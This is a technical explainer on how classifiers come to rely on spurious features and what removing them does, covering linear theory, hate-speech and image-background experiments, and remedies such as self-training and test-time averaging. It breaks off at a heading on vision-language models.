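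All four current language models tested had balanced accuracy above 95% (the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones). Two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. Telling the models that sex counts as a protected characteristic reduced these gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

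Comparing groups on identical templates also showed that some apparent differences came from the test itself. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the templates shared by all groups, the excess error rate for sentences about Black people was 3.6 points.

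Calculating the gap between standard and robust accuracy for each group in this test would make the shortcut seem to harm women less than other groups, when it harms them more. Hy4 Preview's answer changed with the group's name in about 34 of the 325 hateful templates. In most of these, it missed the statement about women and caught the others. Each caught statement adds to its group's gap, because the model would miss it if the name were changed to "women". The missed statement about women adds nothing, because it was already wrong. On Wang and Song's figures, the gap would be roughly 1 or 2 points for women and about 10 points for the average other group.

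## Why training produces the reliance and what removing the feature does

In all three of Khani and Liang's experiments, the core model was slightly less accurate overall than the full model. The Stanford AI Lab summary lists two existing explanations for why removing a feature that doesn't determine the label can reduce accuracy. The core features may contain too little information to predict the label, as in a blurred photograph where the background helps identify the object. Or the removal may damage the core features. In the summary's example, removing gender information from a photograph of an athlete also damages the weights and bar that show which sport it is.

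Khani and Liang analyze a mathematical model in which neither explanation can apply. The core features determine the label exactly, and the spurious feature is a separate number that a developer can drop without changing anything else. Removing it can still raise the error, because a small training set leaves the effects of some core features undetermined, and the spurious feature changes how the model estimates those effects.

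### Training with fewer examples than features

Each item has d core features, z = [z₁, …, z_d]. The label and the spurious feature are both weighted sums of them:

y = θ∗·z and s = β∗·z

The dot means we multiply matching entries and add the results. The weights θ∗ and β∗ are fixed, and there is no noise. Since the label is now a number instead of a category, the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

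The core model predicts θ·z, and the full model predicts θ·z + ws, where w is its weight on the spurious feature s. There are fewer training examples than features, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

The training examples give information about only some directions in feature space. Let Π be the projection onto the directions seen in training. For instance, if the only training example is [1, 0, 0], Π keeps the first entry of a weight vector and sets the other two to zero. The core model learns Πθ∗. It matches θ∗ in the seen directions and gives the unseen ones no weight, because any weight there would increase the norm without improving the fit.

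To find the full model's weights, suppose for a moment that w is fixed. The core features then have to account for the rest of the label, y − ws = (θ∗ − wβ∗)·z, and the smallest weights that do so are Π(θ∗ − wβ∗). The sum of squares to minimize is therefore

|Πθ∗ − wΠβ∗|² + w²

Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = θ∗ᵀΠβ∗ / (1 + β∗ᵀΠβ∗)

The numerator is the dot product of θ∗ and β∗ over the seen directions only. Unless it is zero, the full model relies on s, even though the core features alone would fit the data just as well. Spreading the prediction across more inputs reduces the sum of the squared weights. For example, replacing one weight of 2 with two weights of 1 reduces the sum from 4 to 2.

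### An example with one training point

Khani and Liang illustrate this with a case with three core features, where θ∗ = [2, 2, 2] and β∗ = [1, 2, −2]. The only training example is z = [1, 0, 0], so y = 2 and s = 1.

The core model learns the weights [2, 0, 0]. For the full model, the formula gives w = 2 / (1 + 1) = 1, which leaves core weights of [1, 0, 0]. On any unaltered item, s equals z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, so the full model acts as if it had the weights [2, 2, −2] and no spurious feature:

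| Test item | Value of s | Right answer | Core model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [0, 1, 0] | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| [0, 0, 1] | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

By luck, the shortcut gives the full model exactly the right weight on z₂, but it makes the weight on z₃ worse than zero. Removing s therefore hurts groups whose items vary mainly in z₂ and helps groups whose items vary mainly in z₃. (The paper and the Stanford summary both state this the wrong way round.)

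For groups that vary in both features, we can compare the average squared errors. The core model's prediction is off by 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the full model's by 4z₃. Write Σ₂₂ and Σ₃₃ for the group's averages of z₂² and z₃², and Σ₂₃ for its average of z₂z₃. The core model's error is 4Σ₂₂ + 8Σ₂₃ + 4Σ₃₃ and the full model's is 16Σ₃₃, so removal helps when

Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃ < 3Σ₃₃

If z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated and vary equally, removing the feature halves the error. For example, the error falls from 16 to 8 when both averages are 1. The inequality printed in the paper has different coefficients and would wrongly imply that the error increases.

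### When removal raises a group's error

Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 extends this comparison to any training set and any group. Let θᵤ = (I − Π)θ∗ and βᵤ = (I − Π)β∗ be the parts of the true weights that lie in the unseen directions, and let Σ = E[zzᵀ] hold the group's averages of all products of two features. Neither model makes errors in the seen directions. In the unseen ones, the core model misses θᵤ entirely, while the full model puts wβᵤ in its place:

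Error(core) = θᵤᵀΣθᵤ

Error(full) = (θᵤ − wβᵤ)ᵀΣ(θᵤ − wβᵤ)

Error(full) − Error(core) = w²(βᵤᵀΣβᵤ) − 2w(θᵤᵀΣβᵤ)

As a function of w, the difference is a parabola that passes through zero at w = 0. If βᵤᵀΣβᵤ isn't zero, the lowest point is at

w_best = θᵤᵀΣβᵤ / βᵤᵀΣβᵤ

The weight w_best on s gives the group its lowest error. Removing s raises the group's error exactly when the model's weight w lies strictly between 0 and twice w_best. This means w must have the same sign as w_best and must not overshoot it so far that a weight of zero would do at least as well.

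Training sets w according to how θ∗ and β∗ align in the seen directions, but w_best depends on how they align in the unseen directions and on which of those the group varies in. In the example, w is 1, while w_best is 1 for a group that varies only in z₂ and −1 for a group that varies only in z₃.

More varied training data leave fewer unseen directions. On Double-MNIST, the difference in accuracy between the full and core models shrank as Khani and Liang added training examples. In the linear model, the difference disappears once the examples cover every direction, because both models then predict every unaltered item perfectly. But the full model can still rely on s. In the example, w = 2 / (1 + 9) = 0.2 when the training data cover all three directions, so changing s alone would still change the prediction.

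### Separate features and balanced data don't settle it

Removing the spurious feature is not guaranteed to help, even when a developer knows that the label and the spurious feature depend on entirely different core features. In Double-MNIST, for example, one comes from the left digit and the other from the right.

Consider four core features, with θ∗ = [1, 0, 1, 0] and β∗ = [0, 1, 0, 1], and a single training example [1, 1, 0, 0], for which y and s are both 1. Nothing in the example shows whether z₁ or z₂ produced the label. The core model gives each of them a weight of 1/2. The full model gives 1/3 each to z₁, z₂ and s. Now take two test items, both with a label of 1:

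- For [0, 0, 1, 1], s is 1. The full model predicts 1/3 and the core model predicts 0, so removal increases the error.
- For [0, 0, 1, −1], s is −1. The full model predicts −1/3 and the core model predicts 0, so removal reduces the error.

Khani and Liang prove that, with at least four features and fewer than d − 1 training examples, a training set and two such test sets exist for any nonzero θ∗ and β∗ that aren't multiples of each other. If they are multiples, the full model never has the larger standard error. Separate features do guarantee that removal can't increase the error if the test features are uncorrelated and vary equally. The dot product of θ∗ and β∗ over all directions is then zero, so its values over the seen and unseen directions are negatives of each other, and the weight w has the wrong sign or is zero.

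Another common remedy is to balance the dataset so that the spurious feature and the label are independent, as Dixon and colleagues tried to do for identity terms. We can see why this may fail by writing w in terms of the training data:

w = Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Y / (1 + Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹S)

S and Y contain the spurious features and labels of the training examples, and each row of Z contains one example's core features. If y and s each take the values 1 and −1 and the data are balanced, SᵀY is zero. But the formula has (ZZᵀ)⁻¹, which depends on the core features, between Sᵀ and Y, so balancing the data doesn't guarantee that the full product is zero.

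Suppose there are four training examples, one for each combination of y = ±1 and s = ±1, and their core features point in four perpendicular directions. The core features have length 1 in the two examples where s matches y and length 2 in the other two. Each example then counts in inverse proportion to its squared length:

w = (1 + 1 − 1/4 − 1/4) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 3/7

A model needs large weights to fit an example with faint core features, so using the shortcut s reduces the weights needed for aligned examples by more than it increases those needed for conflicting ones. The model therefore relies on s even though the data are perfectly balanced.

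Khani and Liang also show that the relationship between s and y alone doesn't determine the effect of removal, even when the test set is balanced. For any lists S and Y that aren't proportional to each other, they construct core features for a training set and two test sets that all share the same values of s and y. Removal increases the error on one test set and reduces it on the other.

### The full model never has the smaller robust error

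Either model can have the smaller standard error, but Proposition 2 shows that the full model's robust error is always at least as large as the core model's. Suppose no item's core features have a length above γ. The spurious feature then lies between −γ|β∗| and γ|β∗|, and the tester may set it to any value s′ in that range. The proof finds a permitted value that makes the full model predict exactly what the core model predicts:

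1. With the spurious feature set to s′, the full model predicts (Πθ∗ − wΠβ∗)·z + ws′.
2. Choose s′ = (Πβ∗)·z. The two terms containing w cancel and leave (Πθ∗)·z, which is the core model's prediction.
3. This s′ is permitted. It equals β∗·(Πz), and a projection never lengthens a vector, so its size is at most γ|β∗|.
4. The worst permitted value can't give a smaller loss than this one does. On every item, the full model's worst loss is therefore at least as large as the core model's loss, and averaging over items gives the result.

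(The paper's own proof has I − Π where step 2 needs Π, and with that choice the terms don't cancel.)

In the three-feature example, s′ can range from −3 to 3 for items of length 1. The full model correctly predicts 2 for [0, 1, 0] with the actual value of s, but setting s′ to −3 makes it predict −3, a squared error of 25. The core model's squared error on this item is 4 for any value of s.

The proof works item by item, so it applies to every group separately. Khani and Liang's neural networks aren't linear, but they follow the same pattern. In every group of the lipstick and digit experiments, the full model's robust accuracy was lower than the core model's accuracy, even where the full model's standard accuracy was higher.

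### Removing one of several spurious features

Data usually contain more than one spurious feature, and a developer may know about only some of them. Khani and Liang's Proposition 3 gives the weight on feature number i when the model has several:

wᵢ = (θ∗ᵀΠβᵢ∗ − Σ_{j≠i} wⱼ βᵢ∗ᵀΠβⱼ∗) / (1 + βᵢ∗ᵀΠβᵢ∗)

The Σ here is an ordinary sum over the other spurious features. It subtracts the part of the prediction that those features already account for. If two spurious features overlap in the seen directions and both have positive weights, removing one increases the weight on the other.

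In the paper's example, θ∗ is again [2, 2, 2] and the training example is again [1, 0, 0]. The two spurious features have β₁∗ = [1, −3, 0] and β₂∗ = [1, 0, −3], so both equal 1 in training. The last two columns of this table give the average squared error for groups that vary only in z₂ or only in z₃, with an average square of 1:

| Spurious features available | Weight on s₁ | Model acts like | Error, z₂ group | Error, z₃ group |
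|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 2/3 | [2, −2, −2] | 16 | 16 |
| s₁ only | 1 | [2, −3, 0] | 25 | 4 |
| Neither | none | [2, 0, 0] | 4 | 4 |

Removing s₂ helps the group that s₂ misled, but it makes the model more sensitive to s₁ and raises the error of the group that s₁ misleads. That group does best if the developer removes both features and worst if the developer removes only s₂.

Whether removing one spurious feature makes the model more sensitive to another depends on the overlap in the seen directions. If the overlap is negative and both weights are positive, the subtracted term is negative, and removing one feature reduces the weight on the other. The Stanford AI Lab summary leaves out this dependence and states without qualification that removal increases sensitivity to the other feature.

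For photographs of celebrities, Khani and Liang found a small effect in the predicted direction. A lipstick classifier that received hair color as well as earrings had a standard accuracy of 83.9% and a robust accuracy against earrings of 68.5%. The gap was 15.4 points, compared with 16.8 for the earlier classifier without hair color. Removing hair color also lowered accuracy among people who wore only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%. (The paper's table labels the features differently from its text. The text must be right about earrings, because the second model's figures match those of the earrings model elsewhere in the paper.)

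*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) uses a similar effect on purpose. It shows that removing core features from a linear model increases the weight on a spurious feature that is positively correlated with their contribution. For example, without the information about waterbirds, the model puts more weight on water. The method trains a classifier biased in this way to guess which group each training item belongs to, then uses the guesses to train a fairer classifier.

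### How far the linear account extends to neural networks

The argument depends on training favoring small weights. This is proven for linear regression when gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, starts from zero. For neural networks it holds only approximately. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied networks of one or two ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero. On random data with far more features than examples, gradient descent ended close to the smallest-norm solution but not exactly at it. With n examples and d uncorrelated features of variance 1, the distance between the two solutions is proportional to √(n/d). Earlier work had shown that no such rule holds for every possible dataset.

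Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give stronger evidence that the preference for small weights causes the reliance. Their spurious feature isn't an exact function of the core features, and the labels contain some noise. They measure reliance by replacing an item's core features with those of an unrelated item, for example by putting a truck in front of a boat's background, and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original item's label.

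With more examples than input features and no penalty on the size of the weights, linear regression has zero reliance on average by this measure. Adding a penalty creates reliance, which grows with the penalty at first and fades only when the penalty is so strong that the model's outputs shrink toward zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and standardized, uncorrelated core features, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where reliance is still growing. A developer who tunes the penalty for ordinary test performance will therefore get a model that relies to some extent on the spurious feature.

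Models with many more parameters than examples can rely on the spurious feature even when trained without a penalty. One such model, which passes its inputs through a large layer of fixed random weights, behaves like linear regression with a penalty. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. The model relied clearly on the feature when the function was strongly curved, and hardly at all when it was nearly straight. An ordinary two-layer network trained on colored digits, and on pictures of boats and trucks, also kept its reliance when the explicit penalty was close to zero.

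But small weights aren't the only cause. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyzed linear networks trained on clustered data in which most items belong to clusters that share the shortcut. The networks learn the directions of the large clusters faster, and these directions keep more influence after training, even with unlimited data. If the cluster centers are perpendicular and have length 1, a cluster with a share p of the data gets a weight of size p / (v + p), where v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 1, clusters holding 45% and 5% of the data get weights of 0.31 and 0.05. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the imbalance is much smaller.

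The imbalance can persist even when training discourages overconfident outputs, a remedy researchers had proposed for shortcuts. Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in a small ReLU network and in ResNet-18, an image classifier.

The order in which a network learns features can also make it rely on a spurious one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) trained a two-layer ReLU network on lists of numbers that are each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number is spurious and nearly always equals the label.

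The network learns to use the third number first, and that number's influence grows exponentially. Soon the network gives confident right answers on the aligned items. Training adjusts the weights mainly in response to items with a large loss, and few of those remain, so learning of the true rule almost stops. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if conflicting items are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned items and zero on conflicting ones, after enough training to have learned the rule if the third number hadn't been spurious. Changing the third number turns an aligned item into a conflicting one, so robust accuracy also approaches zero. The network sees fresh examples at every step, so the reliance doesn't come from how training selects among weights that fit a small dataset.

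When conflicting items were more common, the network in their simulations later learned the true rule. It retained the spurious feature, but in a separate set of neurons from the rule. It eventually classified both conflicting and non-conflicting items perfectly, so it would have had no gap between standard and robust accuracy. This qualifies the linear account, in which any nonzero weight on s changes the prediction, because a classifier can keep a spurious feature in its weights without the feature determining any of its answers.

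### Self-training on unlabeled examples

In the three-feature example, the full model acted like a model with the weights [2, 2, −2] and no spurious feature. If a developer could train that equivalent model directly, it would keep the full model's standard accuracy and have no gap. The labeled data aren't enough to find it, since they contain no information about how s depends on z₂ and z₃. Unlabeled examples do contain this information, and they are usually much cheaper to collect. Khani and Liang use them in a procedure called robust self-training:

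1. Train the full model on the labeled examples.
2. Use it to predict labels for a large number of unlabeled examples, giving it their actual values of s.
3. Train a new model without s on the real and predicted labels together.

In the linear setting, if there are more than d independent unlabeled examples, the new model has the core weights Πθ∗ + w(I − Π)β∗ and makes the same prediction as the full model on every unaltered item (Proposition 4). It therefore makes the full model's mistakes on those items, such as predicting −2 for [0, 0, 1].

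In the experiments, self-training recovered between about half and all of the accuracy lost by removing the feature. The figures are percentages of all test items:

| Dataset | Full model | Core model | Self-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Double-MNIST | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Toxic comments | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

The results by group match the theory less consistently. On Double-MNIST, the self-trained model was 56.7% accurate when the two digits differed, closer to the full model than to the core model, as the theory predicts. But among people who wore earrings and no lipstick, it was 58.7% accurate, almost the same as the core model and far above the full model. The network may have read the right-hand digit easily but had trouble detecting earrings in photographs. If so, it couldn't reproduce the earrings' effect on the full model's answers.

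Self-training removes reliance on the entry the developer removed, but it can transfer some of that reliance to inputs the new model still receives, such as the picture of the right digit. It also requires the developer to know the value of the spurious feature for each unlabeled example, and the image experiments used 50,000 of these examples.

### Averaging over edited copies

Methods that change the training, such as self-training or the use of photographs with randomized backgrounds, are no help to someone who can only use a finished model. Matton and colleagues remove the reliance at the time of prediction instead. For each text, an editor creates one copy for every value of the shortcut, the language model gives each copy a probability, and the method takes a weighted average:

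f(x) = Σₛ weight(s) × (model's probability for x edited to have value s)

If the editor works perfectly and the weights don't depend on the text's original value of s, the result can't depend on it either, because every version of the text leads to the same set of copies. A tester would need these same copies to measure robust accuracy, so a tester who uses the same editor will find little or no gap, even if the editor leaves traces of the feature in other people's texts. It is therefore better to test with independently made edits.

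The best weight for each value is the probability, in the training data, that a text with this core content has that value. Users of a finished model don't usually know these probabilities. Matton and colleagues consider three substitutes:

- **Uniform** weights treat all the values equally.
- **Neutral** averaging uses a single copy with a neutral value, such as a biography that doesn't reveal gender.
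- **Model-weighted** averaging gives more weight to copies that the language model itself considers more probable as text.

Under the additive log-odds formula from the lipstick example, any fixed set of weights ranks texts in the same order as the best invariant predictor, although the predicted probabilities may be wrong. Model-weighted averaging can also produce correct probabilities, but only if the likelihoods the language model assigns to texts match its training data and the edits are equally fluent. A fourth method, Select-CTTA, uses unlabeled test texts to check for signs that these assumptions fail, and switches to uniform weights if it finds any.

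The researchers tested six open language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, the model decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender. They fine-tuned the models on data in which one value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other, then reversed this association in the test data.

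The table gives results for models fine-tuned to predict both the text and the label. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies:

| Method | Mathematics, AUC | Mathematics, calibration error | Occupation, AUC | Occupation, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 0.062 | 0.894 | 0.271 | 0.572 |
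| Uniform | 0.700 | 0.153 | 0.913 | 0.176 |
| Model-weighted | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.930 | 0.051 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.152 | 0.930 | 0.051 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.132 | 0.938 | 0.067 |

Without averaging, the models ranked nearly all the mathematics solutions in the wrong order. Averaging did about as well as fine-tuning on data without the shortcut, but fine-tuning requires labeled examples and access to the model's weights.

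When the researchers fine-tuned the models only to predict the label, the models' text probabilities no longer reflected the same training data as their answers. Model-weighted averaging then did worse than uniform averaging on both tasks, and Select-CTTA switched to uniform weights. On the mathematics task, its AUC was 0.676, below the 0.791 from balanced fine-tuning. Averaging can cancel a shortcut's effect, but the model still lacks the knowledge of core features that it failed to learn while the shortcut was available.

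The models also relied on the user's opinion without any fine-tuning. On the reversed mathematics test, uniform averaging raised their AUC from 0.113 to 0.609. On the occupation test, where they relied much less on the shortcut, it raised their AUC only from 0.762 to 0.792. For each answer, the method requires one prediction per value of the shortcut, plus the work of making the edits, and whoever applies it has to know in advance which shortcut to remove.

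## Measuring reliance on image backgrounds

A photograph doesn't store its background separately, so to change it a tester has to cut the object out and paste it onto another background. Xiao and colleagues did this on a large scale to build ImageNet-9, the source of the insect photograph. They grouped some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

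A program called GrabCut traced the outline of each object, and the researchers discarded test images with bad cutouts by hand. To get empty backgrounds, they covered the object in each photograph with copies of a strip of its surroundings. They avoided filling the hole with a neural network, because such a network might have learned that the best way to complete a flower is to add an insect. They then pasted each object onto three kinds of background:

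- **Same class:** a bird goes onto the background of another bird photograph.
- **Random class:** the background comes from any of the nine classes, so it carries no information about the label.
- **Next class:** the background always comes from the next class on a fixed list, so it always points to a wrong label.

Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background in both the same-class and the random-class images. With the same-class images as a control, the difference in accuracy between the two sets should mostly reflect the background's class.

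The results below are for two copies of the same network, ResNet-50. One learned from IN-9L, a larger set of about four times as many photographs from the nine classes. The other learned all of ImageNet's thousand categories, and the researchers translated its answers into the nine classes. All figures are percentages:

| Test images | Trained on IN-9L | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3 | 96.2 |
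| Same-class background | 89.9 | 82.3 |
| Random-class background | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| Difference between the last two | 14.3 | 6.0 |

Without the control, we would attribute the first network's entire 20.7-point drop to the background, even though 6.4 of those points are lost with a background of the right class.

The two networks are about equally accurate on random backgrounds, but the second is less accurate on the control images. Its accuracy therefore differs less between the two sets, which makes it seem to rely on backgrounds less than half as much as the first. It may get less help from a suitable background, or pasted pictures may lower its accuracy more. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer categories nor more training images explained much of the smaller difference.

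### One random background or the worst of thousands

The drop from 89.9% to 75.6% is between two averages, each measured with one background per object. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. Their summary of the paper says this result is for a ResNet-50, and the paper's detailed examples of the search use a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L, so the 87.5% and 75.6% figures probably come from the same network.

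Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 12.5%. It could be lower, because the search counted only errors in which the classifier predicted the background's class. Classifying a bird on an insect background as a fish would also count against robust accuracy.

The number of backgrounds accounts for most of the gap between 75.6% and 12.5%. Most insect backgrounds rarely fooled the classifier, but the most effective one caused it to label 52% of non-insect objects as insects. When any insect background could be chosen for each object, the share fooled rose to 66.55%, and when backgrounds from every class were available, it reached 87.5%.

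One object in eight never took on the class of its background, so some objects must be much easier to recognize than others. If errors on different backgrounds were independent, eight random backgrounds per object would be enough to bring robust accuracy below 12.5%, since 0.756^8 is about 0.107. The test photographs alone supply 3,600 backgrounds from the eight wrong classes, and a search through that many would find one that fools the model for nearly every object.

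The search has no same-class control, and searching thousands of composites will find the faulty ones. Counting only answers that match the background's class is a partial safeguard, because there is no particular reason for a rough edge to make a bird look like an insect.

The 75.6% figure is the better forecast of how the classifier would do in varied new surroundings. But anyone who plans to use the classifier with a fixed camera should worry about the 52% result, because the camera might point at a scene like the one that produced it.

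A single background swap can also miss reliance that another change would reveal. *DECAF* (You, 2026) examines 72 classifiers on ImageNet-9 and includes pairs of images in which changing the background moved the model's score by less than 0.02. For some of these pairs, corrupting the background in other ways changed the model's answer or shifted the probability of the right class by at least 0.20.

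### Which images need their background

Xiao and colleagues also analyzed individual test images, using a weaker ResNet-50 trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 set. For each image, they compared the classifier's prediction on the original photograph with its predictions on the random-class version and on the background alone. About 35% of the images "required" the background, meaning that the classifier was right on the original and wrong on the random-class version. Only 3% had original backgrounds that misled the classifier, so that it got the object right once the background changed.

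The classifier scored 86.0% on the originals and 53.6% on random backgrounds. That net loss of 32.4 points is consistent with these losses of 35% and gains of between 2% and 3%. The backgrounds in ordinary photographs help the classifier far more often than they hurt it, so a developer who studied only its mistakes on the original test set would find little sign that it relies on backgrounds.

But "required" is too strong for some of the 35%. The classifier's accuracy had already fallen to 73.8% with same-class backgrounds, so more than a third of the net loss occurs without any change in the background's class. The pasting itself probably caused some of the failures.

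### Training on random backgrounds

An obvious remedy is to train on images whose backgrounds carry no information. This table compares ResNet-50 networks that learned from different versions of the data:

| Training images | Originals | Same class | Random class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 |
| Same-class composites | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 |
| Random-class composites | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
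| IN-9L originals | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 71.2 |

Training on images with random backgrounds, rather than on the originals, raised accuracy by about 18 points on random-class images and 22 points on next-class images. It also made accuracy almost the same on all three kinds of composite, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 12.7 points.

Most of that drop in accuracy, though, seems to come from training on composite images rather than from losing the background as a cue. The network trained on same-class composites could still use the background, but it lost 10.9 points on the original images. Randomizing the backgrounds lowered accuracy by only another 1.8 points.

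The IN-9L network in the last row still relied on backgrounds, but it was more accurate on random-class images than the network trained to ignore backgrounds, and equally accurate on next-class images. Training on more photographs had made it better at recognizing objects. A small drop in accuracy is evidence of low reliance, but a developer choosing a classifier for unfamiliar surroundings should also look at the accuracy that remains after the drop.

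### Adding noise instead of a new background

Swapping backgrounds requires someone to suspect the background first. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) instead looked for whatever features a network had learned. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi selected the five units near the output of a ResNet-50 that contributed most to predicting the class. Five workers then looked at the images that activated each unit most strongly, with heatmaps of the relevant regions, and judged whether the unit responded to the object itself, another object or the background.

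The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be responding to something spurious, such as fingers in pictures of adhesive bandages. The heatmaps then served as masks marking the core and spurious regions in many more photographs. The method can find features that no one had thought of, but only if they have a location in the picture. The researchers note that it might miss a feature such as a person's gender.

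With the masks, a tester can add random noise to only the core regions or only the spurious regions of an image. Core accuracy is a model's accuracy when the noise is in the spurious regions, and spurious accuracy is its accuracy when the noise is in the core regions. A model that used only core features would have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

Four standard classifiers showed no significant difference between the two. For the class "drake", a male duck, adding noise to any one spurious feature lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while adding noise to any one core feature lowered it by less than 5%.

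Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the masks to all thousand classes and found at least one spurious feature in 357 of them. They measured core accuracy more strictly, by adding noise everywhere outside the core regions:

Altered image = image + noise × (1 − core mask)

The mask is 1 on core pixels and 0 elsewhere, with values in between at soft boundaries. Some of the 42 models had the same ordinary accuracy but very different core accuracy. Training with noise similar to the test noise, together with a penalty on sensitivity to the non-core regions, raised core accuracy by 12 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Because the two kinds of noise were similar, part of the gain may be greater tolerance of noise.

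Noise removes helpful evidence from the background, while a new background can also supply evidence for a wrong answer, as a pond does behind a landbird. A model can therefore have good core accuracy and still be misled by a real scene. Noisy patches are also unlike anything in most training data, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect how unfamiliar the image is.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) avoids altered pictures for this reason. It sorts the unaltered photographs in each class by how strongly the spurious features appear in them. For otters, pictures with a lot of water come first and pictures on land come last. The drop in accuracy from the first pictures to the last measures the model's reliance on these features, though part of the drop may also occur because the otters are harder to see in some pictures.

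### When robustness to pixel changes makes reliance worse

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that a classifier that withstands tiny pixel changes can be more dependent on backgrounds, though we might expect the opposite. They study adversarial training, in which the training images already contain the changes an attacker would make.

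Their theory uses a linear model that predicts y from θ·x. If an attacker may change x by an amount of size ε, the largest error the attacker can cause is

|y − θ·x| + ε × size(θ)

Adversarial training thus adds a penalty on the weights, much like the preference for small weights that produced reliance in Khani and Liang's model. How the penalty measures the weights depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Suppose that a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in training. The weights [2, 0] and [1, 1] then give identical predictions, but their penalties can differ:

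| Limit on the attacker | Size of the weights | [2, 0] | [1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | Largest weight | 2 | 1 |
| Length of the change (ℓ2) | Square root of the sum of squares | 2 | 1.41 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | Sum of the weights | 2 | 2 |

Under the first two limits, sharing the weight with the spurious feature reduces the penalty, because the attacker has to spread a fixed budget over more features. Under the third limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so sharing doesn't reduce the penalty unless the spurious feature has larger values than the core feature. If it is always three times as large, a weight of 2/3 on it alone gives the same predictions and cuts the penalty from 2 to 0.67.

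Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet-9. Nine of the ten trained against ℓ2 changes had a larger accuracy gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds than ordinary networks, compared with five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ changes. One ℓ2 network lost 18.9% of its same-class accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while the ordinary version lost 9.7%. The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, where all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ℓ∞ networks had larger drops than ordinary networks.

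The same networks did worse on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in people's homes, than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. They did no worse than expected on blurred or noisy images, which preserve the link between object and background. Reliance on backgrounds is therefore a more likely cause than general fragility, although ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the camera angle.

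Wang and colleagues got a conflicting result with their sorted photographs. Among 89 models, the adversarially trained ones had the smallest drop in accuracy from pictures with strong spurious features to pictures with weak ones. One possible reason is that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, which leaves fewer correct answers to lose. Another is that water around an otter is missing in one test and misleading in the other. The conflict is unresolved, but high robust accuracy against pixel changes can't replace measuring robustness to background changes.

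### Classifiers in 2026

Newer classifiers still depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 1,137 backgrounds and tested 35 models. They rated backgrounds on a scale from matching to mismatched instead of sorting them into two groups. Two classes are close on this scale if ten existing classifiers represent them similarly, so a hen is close to other birds and far from a television.

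Accuracy fell steadily as the background became less related to the object, dropping by about 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model, between the most and least similar backgrounds. Images at both extremes were pasted, so pasting shouldn't explain the loss. CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, followed the same trend.

These averages over many backgrounds hide exceptions. Natural scenes caused most of the losses, while some backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings, raised accuracy for unrelated objects. The steady decline appeared when the researchers measured distance as classifiers do, but disappeared when they measured it by the meanings of the class names.

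Some failures occurred even though the network had found the object. In one widely used model, many small patches of the image indicated the right class, but the final answer didn't reflect them. Giving those patches more weight raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the method.

### Vision-language models

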